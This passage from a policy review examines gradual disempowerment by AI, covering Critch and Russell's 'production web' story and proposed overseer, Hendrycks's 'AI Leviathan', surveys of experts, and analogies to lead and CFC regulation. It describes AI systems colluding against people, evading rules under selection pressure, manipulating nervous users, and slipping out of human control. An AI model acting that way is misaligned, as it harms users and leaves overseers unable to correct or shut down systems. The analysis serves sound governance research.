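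The tax rate matters too. If officials underestimated the harm and set the tax at $0.4 million, all 1,000 firms would still automate, and the government would collect $400 million against $1 billion of damage. At $0.6 million, none would automate. Real firms gain different amounts from automation, so a mistake would have smaller effects, but officials would still need to estimate the total harm. They couldn't get that estimate from any one firm's accounts, which would show only a $0.5 million profit.

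## Proposals to monitor and steer the automated economy as a whole

The laws on AI developers don't provide the economy-wide information that a tax on automation would need. Two of the 2023 overviews propose institutions that would cover all the AI systems in an economy. Critch and Russell want an overseer to monitor how the systems interact. Hendrycks, in his March 2023 paper, wants cooperating AI systems to restrain the others.

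### Harms sorted by who is accountable

Critch and Russell use a decision tree to sort any harm that AI does to a society into one of six categories. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who use such trees to look for every way a machine could fail.

| Category | Who made the AI, and what they expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is mainly accountable | Trading programs from many firms crash a market together |
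| Bigger than expected | A group that expected no major effect on society | A chatbot gives the same advice to whole groups of friends, who quit their jobs together |
| Worse than expected | A group that expected a large and good effect | An email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its drafts |
| Wilful indifference | A group that foresaw harm as a side effect | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users |
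| Criminal weaponisation | A group outside government that intends harm | Terrorism |
| State weaponisation | A government that intends harm | AI weapons in a civil war |

A story in TASRA shows how diffusion of responsibility can cause harm even when no one makes a mistake. Scientists publish a program that predicts facts about people from public data, and employers use it to predict whether an applicant will be arrested within a year. Applicants who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal. The police use the same program, so they suspect the unemployed and arrest more of them. People discuss the arrests on social media, and their posts become further evidence for the program's predictions. Testing the program's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the predictions come true.

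### The production web

Their longer story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and suggests more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct staff without their help. Other versions replace people at many levels, sometimes including chief executives, and one does engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.

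Most people are better off at first, because goods become cheaper and many workers who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire. Companies that insist on human staff either close or automate too. Automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight then begin to trade with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything. Together they can make everything they need without any company outside the group, which Critch and Russell call the "production web".

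Each company pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by imitating human executives. The web slowly stops helping people and starts harming them. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people need the web's factories to survive and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short. In the best ending, people manage a shutdown and then face decades of hardship.

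Critch and Russell break the story down into four steps:

1. AI spread while it was helping its users.
2. People gradually handed control to it, because companies wanted to work faster internally and to close deals faster by trading with other automated companies.
3. People couldn't agree on when to slow down, or by how much.
4. Once the companies could supply one another, neither production nor consumption gave them a reason to protect human beings.

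Because companies prefer automated trading partners, the pressure to automate grows as automation spreads. Suppose a product needs five deals in a row, and an automated company closes a deal in a minute while one with human staff takes a day. If all five companies have human staff, automating one shortens the chain from five days to about four. If the other four have already automated, the last one causes nearly all the delay, and automating it cuts the total from about a day to five minutes. The other four therefore have a strong reason to replace it.

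The weakest part of the story is its final stage. Real companies have owners, customers and governments that could cut off their electricity, and it isn't obvious why all of them would wait so long. Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, and to ants that feed on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything else. Both are good examples of dependence, but oil companies survive because people still buy their fuel, so they are poor evidence that an industry could continue without human customers.

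The story does suggest measuring how much the automated companies sell to people and how much to one another. Statistical offices already publish tables of what each industry sells to other industries and to households, but the tables don't record whether a person or a program made the purchase.

### Testing products and testing the population

Critch and Russell draw three tasks from the story. Regulators should test algorithms as they test food and drugs. One or more institutions should oversee the "algorithmic economy", meaning the behaviour of all algorithms worldwide. Researchers should create a discipline that combines control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory, because no existing field could judge what those institutions observe.

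Critch and Russell model the testing on the regulation of lead in food, where the harm from any one meal is too small to notice. They add that if lead damaged enough minds, institutions that depend on mentally healthy people could break down. For algorithms, they suggest standard diagrams that show how a system works and where people take part in it. If an insurer had to file such a diagram every year, an inspector could see when a person no longer approved claims. But the diagram would still show a person approving claims even if that person only glanced at each one for 36 seconds.

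Lead also shows why testing products may not be enough. A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. Testing a single meal or litre of fuel could not have revealed this. The finding helped persuade the Environmental Protection Agency to cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90 percent in the mid-1980s. Officials had a single number that everyone could understand, a harm that doctors recognised, and a limited number of refineries to regulate.

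Critch and Russell propose an overseer that would monitor algorithms much as the blood survey monitored lead. It would receive a worldwide report on computing and communications, based partly on audited accounts of computing that companies would have to file. It would look for harmful interactions, even if no company was responsible for them or able to notice them. It would also assess whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the algorithmic economy.

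That last assessment is the part of the proposal most useful for addressing slow failure, because it concerns control directly and can be made before anyone is injured. But it has to begin early. In the production web story, auditors learn little because the companies leave no records that people can easily read. An overseer would need to require readable records while companies still employed people who could write and explain them.

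### Why steering one AI doesn't steer the system

Hendrycks argues that a group of AI systems may not do what its designers want, even if each system has a sensible goal. One of the two reasons he gives is that the goals can conflict. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture was encouraging Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration, was telling them to eat less saturated fat. An AI that divides a task among other AIs could run into the same problem, because each may do its part in a way that defeats the overall task.

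The other reason is that individual choices can together produce an outcome that nobody chose. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even if every resident wants some diversity. Hendrycks concludes that "steering an AI agent is not the same as steering the system".

A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that one of 100 insurers will automate its claims whatever the others do, a second will do so once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on. All 100 automate, although 99 would have kept their staff if nobody had gone first. If the second insurer instead waits for two others, the process stops after the first. An auditor who visited every company would find these two industries almost identical, yet one loses all its claims staff and the other hardly any.

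In this example, a small intervention at the right moment could stop the process, whereas stopping it after 50 companies had automated might take a much larger one. But the overseer would have to know how each company responds to the others, which is harder to find out than how many have automated.

### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks names his institutional remedy after Thomas Hobbes's "Leviathan", a power that people create by giving up some freedom in exchange for order. Among capuchin monkeys the strongest male dominates the rest, but humans can band together against a bully, and weapons help the weak resist the strong. Hendrycks wants AI systems, with human help, to form a similar alliance against any AI that tries to exploit the others or seize power. He thinks engineers should build the means for this cooperation early because, as the history of the internet shows, it is hard to add safety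 to a system that everyone already uses.

He concedes that the alliance works only while no AI is stronger than all the others combined. Forming a strong enough alliance becomes difficult well before that point. If the strongest AI has 30 percent of all the power, AIs with about 43 percent of the remaining power must join forces to outweigh it. If it has 45 percent, the alliance needs about 82 percent of the rest.

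The members might also collude against people. Hendrycks therefore says the Leviathan can't be fully independent of humans, and he looks for an arrangement in which each side needs the other. Corals, for example, shelter algae, which pass them most of the organic material they make. But people may have little to offer advanced AI. Engineers could design AI to function properly only if humans are doing well. Hendrycks thinks selection might eventually favor systems that ignore this requirement, because they would be more efficient.

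Suppose 99 of every 100 AI systems follow a rule that makes them spread 5 percent less successfully in each generation. After about 90 generations, only half follow it, even if nobody decides to abandon it. With a new generation every month, that takes seven and a half years. The Leviathan can prevent this by removing more than 5 percent of the noncompliant systems in each generation. If the rule reduces spread by 30 percent, it has to remove more than 30 percent. A rule is therefore much harder to maintain when it greatly reduces spread, as keeping a person in every decision does.

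Even a Leviathan that worked perfectly might do little about slow failure, because it acts against AIs that break the rules. An insurer's claims software that does exactly what its owner wants breaks no rules. Relying on AI systems to police one another would also hand them another important job and make people depend on the Leviathan too. That might be worth doing to stop a violent takeover, which is the threat Hendrycks mainly has in mind.

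### What to measure

Neither proposal lists specific measurements, but Kulveit and colleagues do so in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They would track AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track AI's role in culture and politics, such as how much of what people read comes from AI and how far AI shapes laws.

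Some indicators of automation are much easier to collect than others. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator is enough, because the relevant figures come from separate kinds of statistics. Investment in AI, its use by firms, the number of robots, data centres' electricity use and employment forecasts each describe a different part of the change. For instance, corporate investment in AI was about $252 billion in 2024, but that figure doesn't show who makes the decisions in the companies that spent the money.

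The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* explains why counting AI users isn't enough. If everyone writes code with AI, programmers may have lost control of their work, or they may simply be getting more done. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a particular job, checking whether they can predict what the system will do, and sending supervisors cases they should reject.

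Moon and Boudreaux (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND, say that no widely accepted measure of the loss of human agency exists. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, they propose measuring decisions directly by identifying "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. They would record how many such coalitions there are, how small they can be, and whether their members are people or AI.

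In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, and there are ten ways to choose those three.

| AI members | Groups of three with only people | Mixed groups | Groups of three with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

People can still outvote two AI members, but a third lets the AI decide without them, even though the share of AI members has risen no faster than before. Counting the AI members would not by itself show that the third appointment differed from the second.

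People can keep all five seats on a committee and still lose control, because an AI may choose the options they vote on. Moon and Boudreaux call this "agenda control" and count it as a separate way of losing power. It would be much harder to detect in a company than in a committee with written rules, since nobody in the company records which options the software left out.

They also recommend testing whether an organisation could go back to human decisions. This would be a practical way to study Critch and Russell's question about shutting down the algorithmic economy. A regulator could ask a hospital, bank or ministry to run an important service without AI and measure how long it took to get the service working. If that time rose from three days to three weeks over two years, the organisation would have lost a good deal of control, however well its AI performed. Institutions sometimes keep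 old skills in case newer technology fails. In 2015, the United States Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

### Who collects the data in 2026

*How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the closest thing to an official count of what AI can do on its own. In this joint project with the Bank of England, researchers counted 177,436 tools that connect AI agents to other software, all publicly released between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that let an agent act, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 24 to 65 percent of monthly downloads. The number of servers that let agents make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, and many of the new ones handle cryptocurrency payments, which may be irreversible.

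This is useful evidence about AI spending, one of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues want, but it falls short of measuring lost control. The project covers only public tools, so it misses a company that lets its own private software approve invoices. A download also doesn't show that anyone used the tool, and software and other computing work accounts for 90 percent of downloads. The full study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), uses the payment tools to show how regulators could monitor such tools as well as what models write.

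AI companies have better data about their own users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it could distort people's beliefs, make value judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. In some, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the answer unchanged. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 100,000 such cases.

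In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who submitted ratings may have changed. Users also rated the moderate or severe cases higher than average. If that holds generally, a company that trains its model to please customers may make the problem worse, and a competitor that refuses may lose customers.

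The study leaves out most of what the overviews mean by enfeeblement. Sharma and colleagues don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By this standard, someone who can no longer navigate without GPS isn't disempowered. A country in which nobody could run an insurer without AI might therefore score well.

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers figures on AI's place in the economy, culture and society. It is the closest existing effort to the dashboard that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but companies don't have to report to it and authorities don't have to read it.

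### What happens when many firms use the same AI

Research on the combined effects of wide deployment has mostly concerned sudden failures. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI governance from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn of "monoculture", in which many organisations use the same few models and share their flaws, and of one failure setting off others. They think that testing a model before release can't predict such effects, and that it is difficult even to establish the present situation. They add that rules for individual organisations work poorly where responsibility is fragmented.

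Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents, and each company has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in any month. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail each month and the other 990 can take over their work. If all the agents share one flaw, all 1,000 companies have a 1 percent chance of failing together each month, and a 70 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and so is each company's assessment of its own risk. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which companies use the same model.

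*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models a similar problem in finance, including how failures spread between agents. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 more, one initial failure leads to two in total. At 0.9, the total is ten. Above one, failures can spread through much of the system. Dividing agents into separate groups and using different models affect how far failures spread, but according to this study, only preventing the original problem or removing the shared exposure lowers the underlying systemic risk.

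Agents may also be able to do things together that none can do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a financial report, for which one agent finds the documents, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth coordinates the work. They argue that AI with general human abilities might first appear as such a network, with no single moment of arrival, and that somebody should watch for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone. As in Critch and Russell's proposal, the overseer would monitor the connections between systems as well as the individual systems.

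### What an overseer could order

Tomašev and colleagues give the most detailed list of powers. They imagine agents trading in a market that is separated from the open internet and the real financial system, with controlled points of contact. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and would have to deposit money before starting a dangerous task. It would lose the deposit if it behaved maliciously or carelessly. Small taxes on transactions would discourage agents from flooding one another with requests. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when they detected dangerous activity.

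Many of these measures would help with events like the flash crash of 2010. American stock exchanges already stop all trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7 percent in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. But circuit breakers react to rapid change, so they can miss gradual automation. Suppose a breaker stopped further automation whenever AI's share of a country's business decisions rose by 5 percentage points in a month. If the share rose by one point a month, it would go from 10 to 90 percent in less than seven years without triggering the breaker. An overseer concerned with slow failure needs a limit on the share itself, and someone has to choose that limit.

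Compulsory delays are more promising. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a pause between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, to give companies and regulators time to respond. A delay would also weaken one of the pressures in the production web story. If every large contract had to wait a day, a company whose staff took two hours to check each one would lose no time by keeping them. However, replacing them would still reduce its costs.

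Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. Of the possible orders, this one most directly addresses the loss of control. It resembles a rule on human oversight, except that the overseer could set the minimum for a whole sector and raise it if the indicators worsened.

Strict limits in one place may move the problem elsewhere. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to rules on particular AI systems by shifting the risk to areas with less supervision. Kulveit and colleagues, who regard most limits on AI as ways to gain time, describe a similar danger when people lose influence over the economy and rely on the state to protect them, because more then depends on their influence over the state. An overseer that monitors the whole economy might notice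 such a shift, whereas an insurance regulator would not.

### Who could act on a warning

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is a working example of whole-system monitoring. The EU set it up in 2010, after the financial crisis, because supervisors had examined banks one at a time and missed the danger they posed together. *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) reports that the ESRB raised its assessment of cyber risk to the financial system from "elevated" to "severe" in June 2026. The ESRB also issued a formal warning that the most capable AI models could increase the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks.

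The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can't order a bank to do anything. According to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026), the board urged financial institutions to strengthen their defences and encouraged the authorities to take the risks into account in their supervision. Authorities must follow the board's recommendations or explain why they haven't, but a warning doesn't impose that duty. A warning can still have an effect because other bodies have the powers the board lacks. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the ECB wrote to them.

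Companies would be less likely to heed a warning about gradual automation. Banks have their own reason to heed warnings about hackers, because attacks lose them money, whereas an insurer makes money by replacing its claims staff. Most of the economy also has no equivalent of the central bank with the right to tell a profitable company that it has automated too much.

| Question | Overseer of the algorithmic economy | AI Leviathan |
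|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Companies that must file reports and submit algorithms for testing | AI systems, and indirectly their owners |
| Which act does it forbid or make costly? | Using untested algorithms or hiding computing use, but not automation itself | Exploiting or overpowering others |
| What triggers it? | Signs that people can no longer shut down or redirect the system | An AI that defects from the alliance |
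| What happens to those who comply when others do not? | Foreign rivals can undercut them unless the rules apply worldwide | The alliance protects them while it is stronger than the defectors |

The Leviathan's members can act against a defector themselves, and as fast as the defector does. This is its main advantage over a board that has to persuade governments by letter, but it would also make the Leviathan's mistakes hard to correct.

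Critch and Russell leave open who should receive the worldwide report, mentioning the whole public, government agencies, an international non-governmental organisation and a professional standards body. Publishing it would let voters demand action, but companies would fight to keep their secrets out of it. A professional body could interpret the report well but could not order companies to act. A government agency could be given that power, though only within its own borders, so countries would have to reach an international agreement before anyone could act on a warning about companies in several of them.

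The agency would also need its powers early. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the tokens (small pieces of text) that models read and write, urges governments to pass the tax before they come to depend on revenue from AI and lose their reason to look after citizens. The same reasoning applies to an overseer, because a government that already drew most of its income from automated companies would cut its own budget by ordering them to slow down.

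## How well the remedies fit a process with no single culprit

Most of the laws and institutions proposed for AI are too new or too hypothetical to judge by their results. The evidence on how well they would work as a set comes mainly from surveys of experts and from older problems that also had no single culprit.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This one covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years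 to September 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

They made one set of estimates assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and another assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the averages for four of the risks they rated most severe.

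| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Of the four risks, competitive dynamics had the largest relative fall in the estimated chance of catastrophe. Inequality and unemployment still carried an 11 percent chance with the mitigations in place. The experts apparently thought practical measures could greatly reduce the risk from competition but would leave a considerable risk from lost jobs.

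Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race among "AI developers or state-like actors", so the fall from 16.6 to 7 percent is an estimate about the developer race. It seems encouraging for the remedies of 2023, but it doesn't cover two insurers that automate because each fears the other. Adoption pressure of this kind has no category of its own.

It is also unclear which measures the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description to a sentence, and they accept that people may have imagined different policies. One expert may have pictured a treaty with inspectors and another a voluntary code on testing. A large fall also doesn't necessarily mean that a risk is easy to reduce. Work on it may already have begun, or the risk may have started higher.

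Two other categories, overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, are closer to slow failure. Loss of agency covers people who delegate key decisions to AI or become "cognitively enfeebled". With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from each was between 5 and 10 percent, since all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent and neither of these was among the five that stayed above 10. One participant put loss of agency at 10 percent without new measures and 5 percent with them, and went no lower because cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment.

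The study was badly suited to measuring this kind of risk. Five years is a short time for a process that may take decades, and the ten areas of harm on the severity scale did not include loss of skill or loss of control over institutions. Overreliance ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have had concerns the scale didn't capture, and acknowledge that gradual social and economic changes are harder to place on it than attacks.

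The figure for unemployment has the opposite problem. As one participant pointed out, if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each spend a year out of work, the loss reaches the $100 billion threshold, even if society is flourishing. So the 11 percent doesn't measure the chance that people lose control of the economy.

All these numbers come from specialists in AI risk, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than the probabilities themselves.

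### Which measures experts favour, and who should take them

Unlike Saeri and colleagues, Uuk and colleagues asked which measures would work. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), they surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. Three received the most support: incident reports combined with the sharing of security information, outside audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. These are all mainly duties for developers, which is natural in a survey about general-purpose models, so an insurer could ignore them when deciding whether to keep its claims staff.

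In the Delphi study, too, the experts gave developers and governments the most responsibility for nearly every risk. A few participants disagreed about jobs and dependence. One argued that makers of solar cells aren't responsible for unemployed coal miners, and that a call centre that adopts a chatbot, not the chatbot's maker, should look after the centre's workers. Another accepted that developers bear the main responsibility for overreliance, but warned that the firms buying their models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations".

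Saeri and colleagues take a similar view of the risks that stayed high. They think safeguards built into models can't resolve problems caused by market structure, such as the concentration of power. In MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they suggest adding competition policy and labour protections, neither of which was among the six suggestions in the "AI Race" chapter.

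### The missing measures for work and skills

Oddly, Hendrycks and colleagues offered no remedy for the unemployment and enfeeblement they forecast, perhaps because they were thinking mainly about how to restrain developers. Labour law already has some tools for restraining employers, though most apply to sudden events.

An American company with 100 or more employees must generally give 60 days' notice before it closes a site or lays off 50 or more people there. In 2025 New York began asking companies that file such notices whether AI or automation contributed. But a company that lets its claims department shrink as people retire doesn't have to file anything. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would require large companies to report regularly the jobs they had cut and the posts they had decided not to fill because of AI. This would cover gradual automation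 much better, but companies would be reporting their own motives, and a manager may prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by poor sales, or the reverse.

Lost skills are a separate problem, since people can keep their jobs and still forget how to do them. Aviation offers a precedent. In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding that pilots were making more errors in manual flight. The FAA had identifiable companies to address, and it didn't need to prove that a particular autopilot had caused a particular error. A financial regulator could similarly tell insurers to settle a random 2 percent of claims without AI and compare the results from year to year. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would settle 2,000 this way, which would take two or three full-time employees if each claim took two hours.

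Such a rule would keep only a few people practiced in the skill, and it would impose a cost that an insurer in another country might not face. But it would be fairly cheap and easy to inspect, and it would apply to the company that is losing the skill.

### Why the evidence on jobs is hard to read

Governments could more easily justify labour measures if gradual automation showed up in employment figures. So far the figures are mixed, even for young workers, who should be among the first affected.

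Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

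These results are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and normally hires eight beginners a year to replace the eight who leave. If it hires only four one year, its hiring halves but its headcount falls by just 4 percent, without any dismissals. The change would show up immediately in a survey of hiring but might not show up for years in a survey of headcount.

The cause is harder to establish. Central banks were raising interest rates sharply in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and companies usually hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive. Expectations may also matter. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, before AI can do the work. In that case firms would hire fewer trainees first, and a study that looked for AI doing trainees' jobs would find little.

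Even a clear result about jobs wouldn't show how much control people have lost. The software company that He and colleagues studied employed more developers by the end, yet people reviewed a smaller share of its code. A regulator who waited for unemployment to rise would have missed that change.

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a more general reason why institutions might react too late. In her "accumulative" scenario, an alternative to a sudden takeover, smaller disruptions weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Researchers usually classify these disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, as social or ethical risks.

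A hospital, for example, may be able to survive a cyberattack because its older nurses remember how to work on paper. It may also manage well without those nurses as long as its computers work, but it can't manage if it loses both. A cybersecurity agency and a labour ministry that each looked only at its own half of the problem could both reasonably conclude that the risk was tolerable.

Kasirzadeh therefore wants governments to rethink how they govern existential risk and to deal with social and existential dangers together. This is a good argument for sharing information between agencies, but it is less clear what an integrated authority would order anyone to do. An authority responsible for everything from disinformation to nursing rosters could easily end up with no clear priorities, and each hospital would still have budget reasons to let the older nurses go.

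Her catastrophe also differs somewhat from slow failure, because a particular event sets off the final collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that may need no such event. In a milder version, growth figures look excellent and people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but the economy responds less and less to what they want.

Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence as likely stopgaps and say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". The limits are likely to be temporary partly because they invite evasion, and partly because companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of the gain on persuading legislators and the public to relax them. The more people these companies replace, the more they have to spend. That seems right as a tendency, but a stopgap that lasts 20 years gives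 a society time to find something better, and the history of other diffuse harms is more encouraging than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

### How governments phased out CFCs

Governments have controlled diffuse harms by regulating a few companies, as they did with lead in petrol. The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under the Montreal Protocol is a closer comparison with AI, because countries had to act together.

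Manufacturers used gases called CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody intended the damage, no single spray can did a measurable amount of it, and a person with skin cancer could not have sued whoever had used the can. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol.

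The treaty limited each country's "consumption", defined as production plus imports minus exports, rather than trying to regulate hundreds of millions of users. If a country made 10,000 tonnes, imported 2,000 and exported 5,000, its consumption was 7,000 tonnes. Officials could work this out from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerators. The first target was to halve consumption by the end of the century. Later amendments ended nearly all of it, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones, with a shared fund to help developing countries pay.

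As supplies shrank, manufacturers redesigned their products. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted controls, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, and it later sold substitutes. A 2022 international scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

The Montreal Protocol does well on the four questions. It bound states, and through them a small number of producers. The act it restricted was easy to define, its deadlines didn't depend on anyone being injured, and its trade rules protected countries that complied. Scientists could also check the overall result by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

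This is strong evidence that the law can limit a harm with millions of contributors. AI has a similar bottleneck in its few developers and chip factories, but its harm depends more on how people use it. A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage whoever releases it, so halving the supply roughly halves the harm. The same AI model can help a nurse check a dose in one hospital and replace the nurse in another.

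A limit on the total supply of AI would probably cut the wrong uses first, those that assist workers rather than replace them. Suppose a company pays a clerk $60,000 a year and could pay $2,000 for an AI that does the same work. A clinic also pays $2,000 for an AI that double-checks its doctors' work, a service it values at $5,000. If a cap on computing raises both prices to $6,000, the clinic will cancel, but the company will still save $54,000 a year by replacing the clerk.

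CFCs also had substitutes that kept food just as cold, so refrigerator owners lost little. But an insurer that decides against automating its claims department has to keep paying the staff whose salaries it wants to save.

### What a slower race would do

Slowing developers is a more promising way to use the same bottleneck, because employers can't automate work that no model can do. Suppose the models on sale can do 30 percent of office work and firms have automated 10 percent. If new models add 10 percentage points a year, all office work becomes automatable in seven years. If development stops, firms can still raise the automated share from 10 to 30 percent, but no further.

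A slower race therefore limits how far automation can go, although it doesn't change any firm's reasons to automate. Regulators wouldn't need to visit insurers for this to work. Licences, compulsory delays and agreements between countries would all help, even if they were proposed with only accidents and weapons in mind. This is the best argument that the remedies of 2023 also apply to slow failure.

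A pause has limits. Better software around an existing model can let it do more, so the 30 percent would still rise slowly during a pause. Young people may still avoid a profession even if they expect AI to take it over in ten years instead of five. And extra time is useful only if somebody uses it, for example to pass the rules on work and skills that the 2023 list lacks.

### Would people let it happen?

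In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that gradual scenarios, like the argument so far, wrongly assume people would mostly go along with automation. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for treating technology as the force that drives events and society as a passive recipient. He objects that their feedback loops all make matters worse and that they leave out those that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes, new laws and open conflict.

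Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations. He also expects countries to diverge, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely. The European Union, for example, may absorb the shock better than the United States because its labour protections are stronger.

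Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI, possibly before it exists. If enough people act on that expectation, they may redirect AI's development or stop it. He doesn't claim that this will end well, since a government might crush the resistance and keep the existing order in place for decades. He also doesn't rule out disempowerment, and thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

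If Jedlička is right, the remedies have a better chance than the overviews imply, because angry voters could trigger a response that a slow failure otherwise would not. His case may be even stronger than he suggests. He says the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the Swing Riots.

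But resistance depends on people knowing they have lost something. The farm workers could see the machine that had taken their winter work. A graduate who is one of the four beginners a firm didn't hire has no workplace to strike in and may never learn why. Enfeeblement may not feel like a loss to someone who gets good answers from an AI all day. Jedlička himself expects some people to grow attached to AI systems and others to depend on the industry for their living, and thinks they could form a bloc that defends further automation. His critique is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show which side would win.

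### Taxes and limits on ownership

A few proposals do aim at automation itself. The most common is a tax on AI. Hendrycks includes one in his textbook, and Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing the revenue that AI produces.

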